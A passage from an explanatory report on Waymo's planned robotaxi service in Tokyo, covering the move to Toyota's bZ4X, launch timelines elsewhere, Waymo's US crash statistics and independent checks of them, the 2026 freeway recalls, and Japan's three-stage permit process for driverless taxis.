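Waymo approves each combination of hardware and software for a specific vehicle and use, so approval for the Jaguar would not cover the Toyota. Favarò and colleagues add that a new sensor suite or base vehicle can lead to reviews beyond the usual twelve criteria.

Waymo's Tokyo Jaguars use its fifth-generation hardware, which has 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars, according to Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver*. The sixth generation has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. If the bZ4X carries the newer version, as seems likely in a car due in 2027, the Jaguars' recordings will have come from a car with different sensors and a different body.

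Small differences in a car's shape can affect how much of the road its sensors cover. If a roof sensor is two metres above the ground, and the front edge of the bonnet is two metres ahead of it and one metre high, the bonnet hides the first two metres of road in front of the car. Raising the bonnet by ten centimetres would lengthen the hidden strip by about 44 centimetres. Waymo has to check that the bZ4X's low-mounted sensors cover the strip hidden by its bonnet, even when one of them is dirty or broken.

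Waymo also has to measure how the Toyota responds to commands. At 40 km/h, a brake that takes a tenth of a second longer to act adds 1.1 metres to the stopping distance. A different turning circle changes which corners the car can take without reversing, and a different weight affects how it stops on a wet road. The planning software needs accurate figures for all of this, or it will choose paths that the car cannot follow precisely.

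If the main brake fails in a supervised Jaguar, a person can press the pedal or steer out of danger, but an empty bZ4X needs backup braking, steering, power and computing that can take over quickly enough to stop the car safely. Testers therefore have to disable components at different speeds and during manoeuvres, and confirm that the backups work together in the bZ4X. The two companies have published nothing on its backup systems.

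Much of the work Waymo has done in Tokyo with the Jaguar should still be useful for the Toyota, because the streets, traffic laws and habits of local cyclists will be the same. Waymo can reuse its maps and test scenarios, and probably simulate what the Toyota's sensors would have detected on a recorded Jaguar trip. Waymo has designed its sixth-generation system so that engineers can rearrange the sensors and adapt the AI to different vehicles (Waymo, 2026).

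Driverless operation in one vehicle does not remove the need for supervised testing in another. In July 2026, months after its sixth-generation system had begun driverless trips in the Ojai, Waymo started running the system in Hyundai's Ioniq 5 with a specialist on board to validate the new vehicle. A new trim is a much smaller change. When Waymo (2026) introduced a silver Ojai with new seats and interior materials in October, it expected to go from road tests to passenger trips within weeks.

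### How long it took elsewhere

Waymo's earlier launches suggest roughly how long Tokyo might take, though their starting points differ. Let's Talk Self-Driving's *Autonomous Driving FAQ* covers Phoenix, Waymo's first commercial market, and *Waymo commences unsupervised operations in San Francisco* (Butcher, 2022) covers that city. The Robot Report covered the plan to begin testing in Miami, and Awan (2026) covered the opening to the public there. Waymo (2024) described the testing of the hardware that later went into the Ojai.

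| Place or vehicle | Starting point | Later stage | Time between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | First public riders, 2017 | Driverless trips for early riders, summer 2019 | About 2 years |
| San Francisco | Invited riders, autumn 2021 | Driverless trips for employees, March 2022 | About 6 months |
| Miami | Testing announced, late 2024 | Open to the public by April 2026 | About 16 months |
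| Ojai | New hardware presented, August 2024 | Driverless trips for employees, February 2026 | About 18 months |
| Tokyo | Manual driving, April 2025 | No driverless trips announced by early December 2026 | 20 months so far |

Waymo's San Francisco rollout looks fast partly because the company had tested around the Bay Area, its home region, long before it invited riders. Miami is a better comparison because Waymo announced testing there within weeks of the Tokyo project and used the same Jaguar model. The public was riding in Miami by the second spring after that. Tokyo has already taken longer, but it also requires driving on the left and dealing with a new country's traffic law and permits, so the extra time doesn't show that the system has performed badly there.

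London shares some of those difficulties, and Waymo has moved through the early stages more quickly there, but quick technical adaptation may not lead to a quick launch. Just Auto's *Waymo starts autonomous drive testing in London* reports that manual driving began in December 2025 and supervised testing had begun by April. Waymo hoped to carry passengers without a driver by the end of 2026. But *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that, as of September, nobody had used Britain's new permit route for driverless services. The city's first robotaxi service, run by Wayve and Uber, operated under ordinary private-hire rules that required a human driver.

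The final stage can be short. Waymo was still preparing for driverless employee trips in San Diego and Tampa on 8 July 2026, and by 14 October anyone could hail a car in either city. At the same pace, Waymo would need to start driverless employee trips in Tokyo by about September 2027 to open to everyone by the end of that year. Waymo would be wise to start earlier because Tokyo is its first Japanese city, although it could meet its 2027 target with a smaller group of public riders.

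The Ojai took about 18 months to go from the presentation of its hardware to driverless employee trips, and Waymo's *Same Driver, new vehicle* (2026) announced the first public riders several months later. The bZ4X should be faster if it uses hardware that Waymo has already proved in the Ojai. But if testing began in the middle of 2027, the car would have to get through supervised driving, the review and staff trips in six months to carry the public that year. The Ioniq 5 should soon provide a better estimate, because Waymo is putting existing hardware into another carmaker's vehicle. Five months after supervised driving began in the Ioniq 5, Waymo had not announced driverless trips in it.

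## What Waymo's safety record shows, and how far it applies to Tokyo

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles in the United States with no human driver. They had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. An outside study of earlier data found almost the same reduction. This is strong evidence that the system drives well on ordinary streets in five American metropolitan areas. The evidence does not cover freeways, where Waymo suspended rides in November after cars kept entering roadworks, and it cannot be used to calculate a crash rate for Tokyo.

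### The American figures

Waymo does the analysis itself, using crash reports that federal rules require it to file. The analysis covers Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts a crash as an injury crash if the driverless car made contact with something and anyone inside or outside the car was hurt, regardless of who was at fault.

Waymo had 0.67 such crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. Over the whole distance, Waymo had about 182 crashes, and human drivers would have had about 1,023. The difference is the 841 fewer crashes that Waymo reported in September. Waymo also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle.

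Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals, which show how much chance could have affected the result. A count of 182 is consistent with a long-run average of roughly 157 to 210, so the true reduction would be between 79% and 85% if the human benchmark is right. The intervals don't account for errors in the benchmark, which could matter more than chance.

The reduction varies a lot by type of crash:

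| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Following an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

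Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's total. A careful driver can do much less to avoid being hit from behind than to avoid hitting the car in front.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and total traffic in the counties where it operates, and keeps only the data for passenger vehicles on non-freeway roads. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars collide after driving 100 miles each, that is one crash but two crashed vehicles in 200 miles. A robotaxi fleet normally has only one vehicle in a crash, so comparing it with crashes per mile would make its relative crash rate look about twice as high as it is.

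The next step adjusts for location. If a robotaxi does half its driving in a district with four crashes per million miles and half in one with two, its benchmark is three, even if most human driving happens in the district with fewer crashes. Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day in the same way, because the traffic figures are annual averages.

Finally, Waymo raises the human crash rate to account for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which it assumes are 32% of the total. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction from 82% to about 74%. The correction is reasonable because Waymo has to report even minor crashes, but the 32% is a national estimate and may not fit each city.

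The percentage reduction also depends heavily on the local human crash rate. Waymo's injury crash rates were fairly close in San Francisco (0.67) and Los Angeles (0.86), but the reduction was 90% in San Francisco and only 65% in Los Angeles, mainly because the human rate was 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Tokyo will have its own human rate, so none of these percentages can be applied there directly.

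### "Over 15 times" and "up to 20x" safer

In the September announcement of the Tokyo service, Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana called the system "over 15 times safer than human drivers", without naming a type of crash. In the October announcement with Toyota, her colleague Dmitri Dolgov said it was "up to 20x safer" for serious crash injuries.

Both numbers probably come from the same measure at different dates. In June, Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries through the end of March, which is one such crash for every 16 or 17 expected at the human rate. The September update raised the reduction to 95%, or one in 20. Waymo has not confirmed that "over 15 times" came from the June figure, but the date and the arithmetic are consistent with that.

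"Serious" here means a death or an injury that the police record as incapacitating. The 82% reduction for injuries of any kind makes Waymo's rate five to six times lower, which is a much better guide to its whole record.

The serious-injury figure also rests on very few events. Waymo's rates imply about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had 58, a ratio of about 19. One more Waymo crash would have reduced the ratio to below 15. The 95% interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true ratio could be from about 7 to more than 90. Even a ratio of 7 would be a large improvement, but there are too few crashes to distinguish a ratio of 15 from one of 20.

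### What outside researchers found

Researchers inside and outside Waymo have tested parts of this result, including in peer-reviewed journals. Waymo's method follows papers by its own researchers, the latest of which appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 and covered 56.7 million miles. Peer review checks the method but doesn't make the work independent. Waymo publishes its mileage and the identifier of every crash it counts, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

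The best independent check is by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. They read Waymo's crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, rather than estimating how many crashes go unreported. Most were too minor to report. Based on the remaining 64, Waymo's crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers (95% interval 60% to 75%), and its injury crash rate was 81% lower (68% to 89%).

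This agreement is more impressive because the underlying rates are so different. Teoh and colleagues found 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, each less than half the corresponding rate Waymo published. They used a stricter rule that excluded minor Waymo crashes, and their human benchmark covered whole urban areas and didn't correct for unreported crashes. These choices lowered both rates by a similar proportion, so the ratio stayed the same.

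Their results varied more by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco for crashes of all severities, and a rate 4% above the human rate in Austin, where Waymo had just two crashes. The study also included only three crashes with cyclists, too few to be useful. They put Waymo's rate 19% above the human rate, but the interval ran from 62% below the human rate to more than three times as high.

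Injuries are harder to compare because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody on board, so fewer people could get hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used crash reports from all American operators of automated cars and found that 28% of the more severe driverless crashes involved an injury, compared with 66% for human drivers. Among occupied driverless cars the share was 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anybody is inside, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is just as large. This is a good answer, but empty cars still lower the injury figures.

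Jang measured which types of crash Waymo's cars have, not how often they crash. Collisions while turning across another vehicle's path made up less than half as large a share of Waymo's crashes as of human drivers' crashes. This is encouraging for right turns in Tokyo, but Jang used a language model to classify the crashes and could not fully check its classifications in this category.

Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which it summarises as showing 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. The insurer Swiss Re led the study with Waymo. Claims data avoid the problem of police reporting, but claims depend partly on legal liability, so they measure something slightly different.

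### Closed lanes and police signals in 2026

Waymo leaves freeways out of its crash comparison because it has driven too little on them, but several of its most serious failures of 2026 happened there. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars, according to Miller's (2026) *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that cars had driven past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones.

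The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, described three Waymos entering an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame (Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The next day, another Waymo approached police who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. It tried to overtake them and briefly drove onto the shoulder before they blocked it.

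The department barred Waymo from California's freeways on 11 November. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, this was the second halt to the company's freeway rides in the state that year. Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere else too. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five affected areas as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The California restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

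On 20 November Waymo announced two recalls. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) attributes one to closed freeway lanes and the other to manual traffic control. Each appears to cover the entire fleet of 4,488 cars. Waymo had no permanent remedy for the closed-lane problem by the end of the month, so it kept the cars off freeways. The other recall concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand, which Waymo had already corrected with a software update by the time it filed the recall.

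Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents, so they would not have appeared among its injury crashes even if the comparison had included freeways. Crash figures leave out dangerous driving that does not cause a crash. It is also worrying that the problem returned after the June recall, because it means Waymo's first fix did not work reliably.

Both recalls include cars with the fifth-generation hardware that Waymo uses in Tokyo and cars with the sixth-generation hardware that the bZ4X will probably carry. The freeway failure could recur in Tokyo if the service used the Metropolitan Expressway, where lanes are routinely closed at night. The partners have promised rides across "key Tokyo neighborhoods" but have not announced any expressway routes.

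Waymo's cars will not be able to avoid roadworks on ordinary streets. In Tokyo, roadworks often leave one lane for both directions, with a guard at each end directing traffic with a light baton. These guards usually work for private security companies, and their signals do not have the legal force of a police officer's, but a car that ignored them could meet oncoming traffic with no room to pass. Japanese police signals also differ from American ones. When a Japanese officer holds both arms out sideways, drivers facing the officer's front or back must stop, while traffic moving parallel to the arms may go. The software correction for American hand signals might help the cars notice a person directing traffic, but Waymo would have to test the Japanese signals separately.

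Rivers also mentions a flood-related recall earlier in the year. Tokyo has sudden summer downpours and many underpasses that can flood, so the same problem could happen there.

### What should carry over to Tokyo

Some of Waymo's advantages do not depend on the country. Its system doesn't drink, tire or look at a phone, and its sensors cover all sides of the car. Its low rates of single-vehicle crashes and of crashes in which it rear-ends another car should largely carry over to Tokyo. Running empty between passengers should also still reduce injuries, because no one is inside to be hurt, although this does not reflect driving skill.

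But the same advantages may reduce crashes by a smaller percentage in Japan. The American benchmark includes drunk and reckless drivers. Alcohol-impaired drivers are involved in about 30% of American road deaths, while drink-driving accounts for only around 5% of fatal crashes in Japan. A robotaxi therefore has less room to improve on human drivers there. It would also replace professional taxi drivers, who may crash more or less often than the average driver. Waymo has found no suitable public data on taxis in the United States, but Japanese taxi companies already report their mileage and serious crashes to the transport ministry, MLIT. These reports could help create a better benchmark. Comparing robotaxis with average drivers is also a lenient test, because Japan's permit rules refer to a competent and careful human driver.

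Lower speeds should reduce the harm from crashes in Tokyo. Since September 2026, the default limit on Japan's narrow residential roads has been 30 km/h. A car at that speed carries 44% less energy than one at 40 km/h, and a pedestrian or cyclist is more likely to survive being hit. Waymo also has plenty of experience on slow roads, since nearly half its crashes in the IIHS sample happened where the limit was 25 mph (40 km/h) or less.

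Waymo's record is harder to apply to Tokyo's mix of road users. Pedestrians and cyclists make up about half of the people killed on Japanese roads, compared with roughly a fifth in the United States, and more than 40% of Tokyo's injury crashes involve a bicycle. Waymo had nine crashes with cyclists against an expected 65, which is a good result, but it was driving on streets where cyclists are less likely to come off the pavement or ride past within arm's length. Teoh and colleagues mention a federal investigation into a Waymo that struck a nine-year-old near a school; the child had minor injuries. In Tokyo, many children of that age walk to school without an adult, along streets with no pavement.

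Junctions also need local evidence, because a mistake specific to left-hand traffic, such as checking the wrong lane first, could not have appeared in Waymo's American record. Waymo's biggest improvement by number was at junctions, and good sensors and cautious prediction should still help when traffic drives on the left. Crashes in which another driver rear-ends a Waymo vehicle depend partly on how closely Tokyo drivers follow and how they react when a robotaxi hesitates.

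Waymo's record is also limited as evidence of how its cars would handle Tokyo's weather, which includes a rainy season and typhoons. Well over half the driverless miles were in Phoenix and Los Angeles, which are dry cities, and only two of Waymo's 64 crashes in the IIHS sample happened on wet roads.

The American result also combines miles from all of Waymo's hardware and software versions, and none of those miles were driven in a bZ4X. Teoh and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to Waymo's future locations, even within the United States.

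### What 100 cars could show in a year

Suppose the Tokyo fleet reaches 100 cars and each one drives 200 km a day, which is an assumption and not a published figure. Together they would cover 7.3 million km in a year. If they had no injury crashes, the true rate would still not be zero. The rule of three gives an approximate upper limit with 95% confidence by dividing three by the distance:

3 ÷ 7.3 million km = 0.41 injury crashes per million km.

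A fleet with this crash rate would have three crashes in the year on average, and about a 5% chance of having none.

Japan's National Police Agency recorded about 291,000 injury crashes in 2024. MLIT estimates that vehicles in Japan cover roughly 700 billion km a year, so the national rate is about 0.42 injury crashes per million km. A first year without any injury crashes would therefore barely be enough to show that the robotaxis had a lower rate.

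The national rate is too strict a comparison because it counts crashes rather than crashed vehicles and includes expressways and quiet country roads. Tokyo has about a tenth of Japan's injury crashes but only around 5% of its vehicles. If it also has 5% of the traffic, its rate is about 0.8 injury crashes per million km, and higher still if every crashed vehicle is counted. A year without an injury crash would be quite convincing against that rate.

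A year without an injury crash is far from certain, though. At Waymo's published American rate of 0.42 per million km, the fleet would have about three injury crashes, or about one under the stricter IIHS method. Waymo's American rate matches Japan's national rate by coincidence. The match does not mean that Waymo drives like an average Japanese motorist, because Waymo counts any alleged injury, while Japanese police generally need a medical certificate before they record an injury crash. A fair comparison in Tokyo would have to use the same definition for Waymo and human drivers.

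With even one injury crash, the 95% interval would run from almost zero to 0.76 per million km, which includes the national rate and nearly reaches the rough Tokyo rate. Several years of driving or a larger fleet would narrow the interval. Minor collisions and hard braking are more common, so they could reveal problems sooner, but they are less reliable guides to serious harm.

A year of driving by 100 cars would be far too little to show whether they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Japan recorded 2,663 road deaths in 2024, or about 0.0038 per million km. At that rate, 100 cars would average one death every 36 years, so a fleet with average human drivers would have about a 97% chance of no deaths in its first year. Even after a year with no deaths, the upper limit on the robotaxi fleet's death rate would be 0.41 per million km, more than 100 times the national rate.

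To bring that limit down to the national rate, the fleet would need to drive about 790 million km without a death, which would take 100 cars 108 years or 10,000 cars 13 months. Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths, because the 271 million miles (437 million km) it has driven in the US are too few for a statistically significant result. For years, any judgement about fatal crashes in Tokyo will have to be based on American data, less severe crashes and simulation.

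## The permits a driverless taxi needs in Japan

A robotaxi needs three approvals before it can carry paying passengers in Tokyo. The transport ministry, MLIT, has to approve the driving system. The public safety commission, which oversees Tokyo's police, has to permit driverless operation. MLIT then has to approve automated driving as part of the taxi business. Commissions around Japan had issued 12 driverless permits by May 2026, apparently all for buses, shuttles and carts on fixed routes. Waymo and its partners had not announced an application for any of the three approvals by early December.

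### What supervised testing already allows

Waymo has not needed these approvals yet because its cars in Tokyo still legally have a driver. Nihon Kotsu's drivers sit at ordinary controls, watch the road and remain responsible for the driving, even while the Waymo Driver software is steering. Since 2016 the police have allowed such tests on public roads without a special permit, as long as the car meets the usual safety standards and the driver can take over immediately.

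Testers need a road use permit from the local police if the driver sits at a remote post or the car has unusual controls, according to *審査に必要な手続の透明性・公平性を確保するための取組* (2024), MLIT's guide to the procedures. Waymo could use this route to take the person out of the car, but someone would then have to drive it remotely. Waymo's remote staff in the United States normally advise the driving system rather than drive the car themselves, so this route does not suit the service the company is planning.

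Taxi law applies only to paid trips. If Waymo first gives its employees free rides in driverless cars, it will need the first two approvals but not the third.

### The order of the approvals

The applicants in this table are inferred from the companies' roles, because Waymo and its partners have not said which company will apply for each permit.

| Approval | Likely applicant | Who decides | What they examine |
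| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated driving device (Road Transport Vehicle Act) | Waymo or Toyota | MLIT | Whether the system is safe, and under what conditions |
| Specified automated operation (Road Traffic Act) | Waymo or Nihon Kotsu | Public safety commission | Whether the operator can run cars without drivers on these roads |
| Taxi business (Road Transport Act) | Nihon Kotsu | MLIT's regional transport bureau | Whether passengers will be as safe as with a driver |

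The applicant must attach MLIT's conditions for the driving system to the second application, and both earlier approvals to the third. A delay with the driving system therefore holds up both later applications, although the companies can prepare the other documents in the meantime.

Several companies divided the work in Eiheiji, the town with Japan's first Level 4 passenger service. Yamaha supplied the carts, Mitsubishi Electric the driving device and Soliton Systems the remote monitoring. A consortium cannot apply under the Road Transport Vehicle Act, so a national research institute applied for the group. A local company, ZEN Connect, became the operator under the Road Traffic Act. Toyota and Waymo would likewise have to choose one applicant for the bZ4X's driving system.

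### Approval of the driving system

Parliament amended the Road Transport Vehicle Act in 2019 so that MLIT could regulate a Level 3 or Level 4 system as vehicle equipment, much as it regulates brakes. The Act calls the system an automated driving device. MLIT's *自動運転ワーキンググループ 中間とりまとめ* (2025), an interim report by a working group, gives the basic requirement in the ministry's safety standards: while operating, the device must not endanger other traffic and must keep the people on board safe. The standards also cover the device's data recorder and a marking on the outside of the car.

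MLIT approves the automated driving device only for certain places, speeds and weather, which makes the operational design domain legally binding. If it approved the bZ4X for nothing heavier than light rain, Waymo could not run the car without a driver in a typhoon, however well the system had performed in simulation.

A company needs permission from the MLIT minister before sending a software update over the network that could make a car fail the safety standards. Waymo might therefore have to wait for permission in Japan to make a change like its recent American correction for police hand signals. Work that could affect the automated driving device also counts as specialised maintenance, so the garage that maintains the Tokyo fleet needs certification for it.

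The bZ4X keeps its steering wheel, so it avoids the individual exemption that Japan requires for cars without driver's controls. Such cars need an exemption because Japan's safety standards for brakes, steering and mirrors were written for cars with a human driver. MLIT plans to rewrite these standards. Its working group asked, for instance, whether a car with no driver still needs a rear-view mirror, and whether a brake warning should go to the passengers or to someone at a remote site.

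### A Japanese-built car and an imported one

Building the car in Japan saves some paperwork. An operator that imports a taxi independently has to file a notification showing that the vehicle meets Japanese standards. A bZ4X built in Takaoka would not need one. Toyota already has approval for the ordinary bZ4X and knows MLIT's procedures well.

If Toyota obtained type designation for the finished robotaxi, the advantage could be bigger. This procedure lets a manufacturer have a design approved once and then certify each identical car itself, without presenting it for inspection. Honda obtained type designation for a car with a Level 3 system in 2020, so the procedure can cover an automated driving device. It would suit cars that leave the factory with Waymo's hardware installed. Toyota has not said whether it will seek type designation, and the savings might be small for an initial fleet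 of a few dozen cars.

The examination of the driving system itself should be no easier for the Toyota than for the Jaguar. MLIT will need to know how the Waymo Driver handles a cyclist in Shinjuku whether the car was built in Japan or Austria. The Jaguar has an advantage here because Waymo has much more evidence of how it drives in Tokyo. If Waymo opens with Jaguars and adds Toyotas later, it will also need approval for the driving system in each model.

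### MLIT's safety guideline

The basic requirement in the safety standards does not tell engineers how well a car has to drive. MLIT therefore published a safety guideline in June 2024 for Level 4 vehicles that carry people or goods. It issued the current version in September 2025. The working group had set out four principles for the revision that May:

1. The automated vehicle obeys the Road Traffic Act.
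2. It does not cause an accident as long as other road users obey the Act too.
3. If others break the Act, it still avoids an accident as far as possible.
4. If it cannot avoid the accident, it reduces the harm as far as possible.

The first principle does not require the device to take over every legal duty of a driver. People have to help an injured person into an ambulance, for example, because the device can't.

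To check a vehicle against these principles, the company identifies dangerous situations the vehicle could meet and turns them into test scenarios. It then shows through simulation and test-track driving that the vehicle handles them safely. In one scenario, a child might run out from behind a parked van, with the distance and speed varying from test to test. An economy ministry programme has developed 58 basic scenarios and recently added others with blind spots, according to the government's digital society council (デジタル社会推進会議).

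The vehicle has to do at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". This is stricter than matching the average driver, but it does not require the vehicle to avoid every collision. As an illustration, suppose a competent driver reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared. At 40 km/h, the car travels 8.3 metres before the brakes act and another 8.2 metres while stopping, or about 17 metres in total. If a child appears 20 metres ahead, the robotaxi has to stop in time. If the child appears 12 metres ahead, the human driver would still hit the child at about 30 km/h, so the robotaxi must not hit the child any faster than that. A reaction time of one second would add almost three metres to the stopping distance, which shows why MLIT wanted to define the competent driver more precisely.

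The method depends on someone thinking of the right scenarios. A car could pass every test with children and parked vans and still drive into a closed lane, as Waymo's cars did in California. MLIT's working group also wanted manufacturers and regulators to monitor vehicles in service, which should help them find situations the tests missed.

The first version of the guideline suited small buses better than taxis. Under it, companies were asked to look for dangerous points along the route and could compensate for a less capable driving system by changing the surroundings, for example with a guardrail where people might step off the pavement. Waymo cannot install guardrails throughout central Tokyo. For robotaxis without a limited operating area, MLIT accepted a draft international assessment method as one option. MLIT had also found that some vehicles under review did not reliably detect a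 person lying in the road, so the guideline required vehicles to have this ability.

### The United Nations rules

The method for assessing robotaxis comes from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, or WP.29, a UN body in which countries agree on common vehicle standards. In June 2024 it approved a document on the safety of automated driving systems and how to assess them. Its members then worked on binding rules for more advanced systems, including Level 4, and aimed to agree on them in June 2026. Japan holds a vice-chair position and wants the rules to reflect its manufacturers' technology.

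It is unclear whether WP.29 agreed the rules on schedule or whether Japan has adopted them. A document from Japan's Digital Society Promotion Council (デジタル社会推進会議), dated 21 July, still described agreement in June as "expected", presumably because nobody had updated the sentence. Even if the rules were agreed in June, they would not have taken effect immediately. The UN's first regulation for a Level 3 system was adopted in June 2020 and came into force in January 2021. On a similar timetable, the new rules would apply no sooner than early 2027, in the middle of Waymo's preparations.

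Waymo does not have to wait for the UN rules, since Japan already approves Level 4 systems under its national standards. The rules could make it easier to use the same evidence in Japan and Britain, but they could require changes to cars that Waymo has already prepared. When MLIT revises a standard for automated driving devices, it normally gives manufacturers time before new cars must comply. It decides case by case whether cars already on the road must comply too, and it can require them to do so at once if there have been serious accidents.

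### The permit to drive without a driver

The second approval is a permit for "specified automated operation", the Road Traffic Act's term for Level 4 driving with no driver. The prefecture's public safety commission grants it under a 2022 amendment that came into force in April 2023. Waymo would apply to the Tokyo commission for the service with Nihon Kotsu, and would need another permit to expand into a neighbouring prefecture. The commission for the bZ4X would depend on where the car operates, which is still undecided.

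The applicant submits an operation plan that lists the vehicles, the route, the dates and times of operation, and what the staff will do if something goes wrong. The route may be the most difficult part for a taxi operator because a taxi, unlike a bus, might use any street in its area. Waymo would presumably have to list every road it wants to use and show that its cars can handle all of them.

A set of slides on the permit system, *特定自動運行に係る許可制度の創設について*, summarises the five criteria the commission applies. The vehicle must be able to drive without a driver, and the operation must stay within the conditions MLIT has set. The operator must be likely to carry out its legal duties smoothly and reliably, and the vehicles must not seriously obstruct other traffic. The operation must also carry people or goods and benefit local residents.

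Waymo's employee trips could have trouble meeting the last criterion, because rides for its own staff do little for residents. The company would probably have to present these trips as the first stage of a public service. A public taxi service should meet the criterion more easily, especially if it runs at night, when cabs are hard to find. Obstruction may be a more serious concern in Tokyo, where one stranded car can block a street.

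Before it grants a permit, the commission has to ask MLIT about the first two criteria and the heads of the municipalities along the route about the benefit to residents. If the service covered all seven wards where Waymo has been testing, the commission would have to consult seven ward mayors. The slides describe this as hearing their opinions, so a mayor does not appear to have a veto, but the commission might hesitate to override strong local opposition. Local governments can also set up a committee with the operator, the police and MLIT to deal with problems before the formal application.

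A permit does not automatically cover later expansion. The operator needs approval for significant changes to its plan and has to notify the commission of minor ones. Waymo wants to start with a small fleet and gradually add cars and neighbourhoods, so it could be applying for changes for years. MLIT's guide says later applications will not have to repeat information from the first.

The commission can issue instructions or revoke the permit if the operator breaks the law. After a crash, a police station chief can temporarily suspend it. If a single permit covered Waymo's Tokyo fleet, a suspension after one bad crash could stop every car.

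### The operation supervisor

Although nobody drives the car, the operator has to appoint an operation supervisor, who can ride in the car or work remotely. A robotaxi with a supervisor on board would count as Level 4, but it would save little on wages because an employee would ride on every trip, so Waymo's plan for Tokyo only makes business sense with remote supervisors.

A remote supervisor needs equipment that shows what is happening in and around the car, and must keep checking that it works. If the equipment fails, the supervisor must end the driverless operation. The supervisor does not have to steer or brake remotely, because a Level 4 system must be able to stop safely by itself.

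After a crash, the supervisor must call the fire service, which runs Japan's ambulances, report the crash to the police, and send a member of staff to the scene. The operator therefore needs staff close enough to reach any of its cars quickly. A team at one depot could cover a small area, but a service across seven wards would probably need several bases.

The supervisor or other staff also have to respond when a police officer gives instructions at the scene. If an officer closes a junction after a fire and waves cars into a side street, the Waymo Driver may recognise the signal and follow it. If it stops instead, the staff have to find out what the officer wants and get the car out of the way. This duty makes Waymo's November recall over police signals less alarming for Tokyo, although human help will take longer than a correct response by the car.

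A driverless car may also stop because it cannot work out how to proceed, perhaps behind a lorry that is unloading. In the year to March 2026, the police studied when a distant person may give the system information or advice so that it can continue, according to デジタル社会推進会議. They have worked out a general approach to such "remote support". Waymo's American service already relies on similar help. If advice is not enough, a technician can get in and drive the car away with the normal controls.

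### One person watching several cars

In Eiheiji, one person monitors three carts. 国土交通省's *自動運転移動サービス社会実装・事業化の手引き* (2024) describes them as seven-seat vehicles that follow a cable in the ground along a two-kilometre path at up to 12 km/h. Monitoring three taxis near Shibuya station would be much harder. The government still wants one person to be able to monitor several vehicles, and eventually dozens, because automated driving will do little to ease the driver shortage if every vehicle needs its own supervisor.

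The savings depend heavily on the number of cars per person. A post that is open around the clock takes about 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, before holidays and sickness. For 100 taxis:

| Cars per supervisor | Posts | People needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 420 |
| 3 | 34 | 143 |
| 20 | 5 | 21 |

The official documents on the permit do not appear to set a fixed maximum number of taxis per supervisor. The commission has to be satisfied that the supervisor can do the job reliably, so the number will depend on how often the cars need attention. If each taxi needed two minutes of help an hour, 10 taxis would keep a supervisor busy for 20 minutes of each hour. With 30 taxis, the supervisor would be busy for the full hour, and cars would often have to wait for help. The risk is greatest when many cars run into trouble at once, for example in a sudden downpour or when traffic lights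 fail.

Mobile networks can also limit the number of vehicles. Trial operators have found weak signals on parts of their routes, and the Digital Society Promotion Council (デジタル社会推進会議) warns that several vehicles together may need more upload capacity than the network can provide. Ten cars waiting outside the same station, each sending five megabits of video per second, would add 50 megabits per second to the phone traffic on the local network. Using several mobile operators at once would help, as would the newer 5G equipment that the government is subsidising.

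The required quality of the connection is still unclear. At a government working group meeting in May 2026, a member asked how an operator could prove that it had constant contact with a car in a tunnel. The police replied that they would judge such questions case by case. This gives Waymo some room to argue for its own arrangements but makes it harder to know in advance what will be good enough.

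### The approval under taxi law

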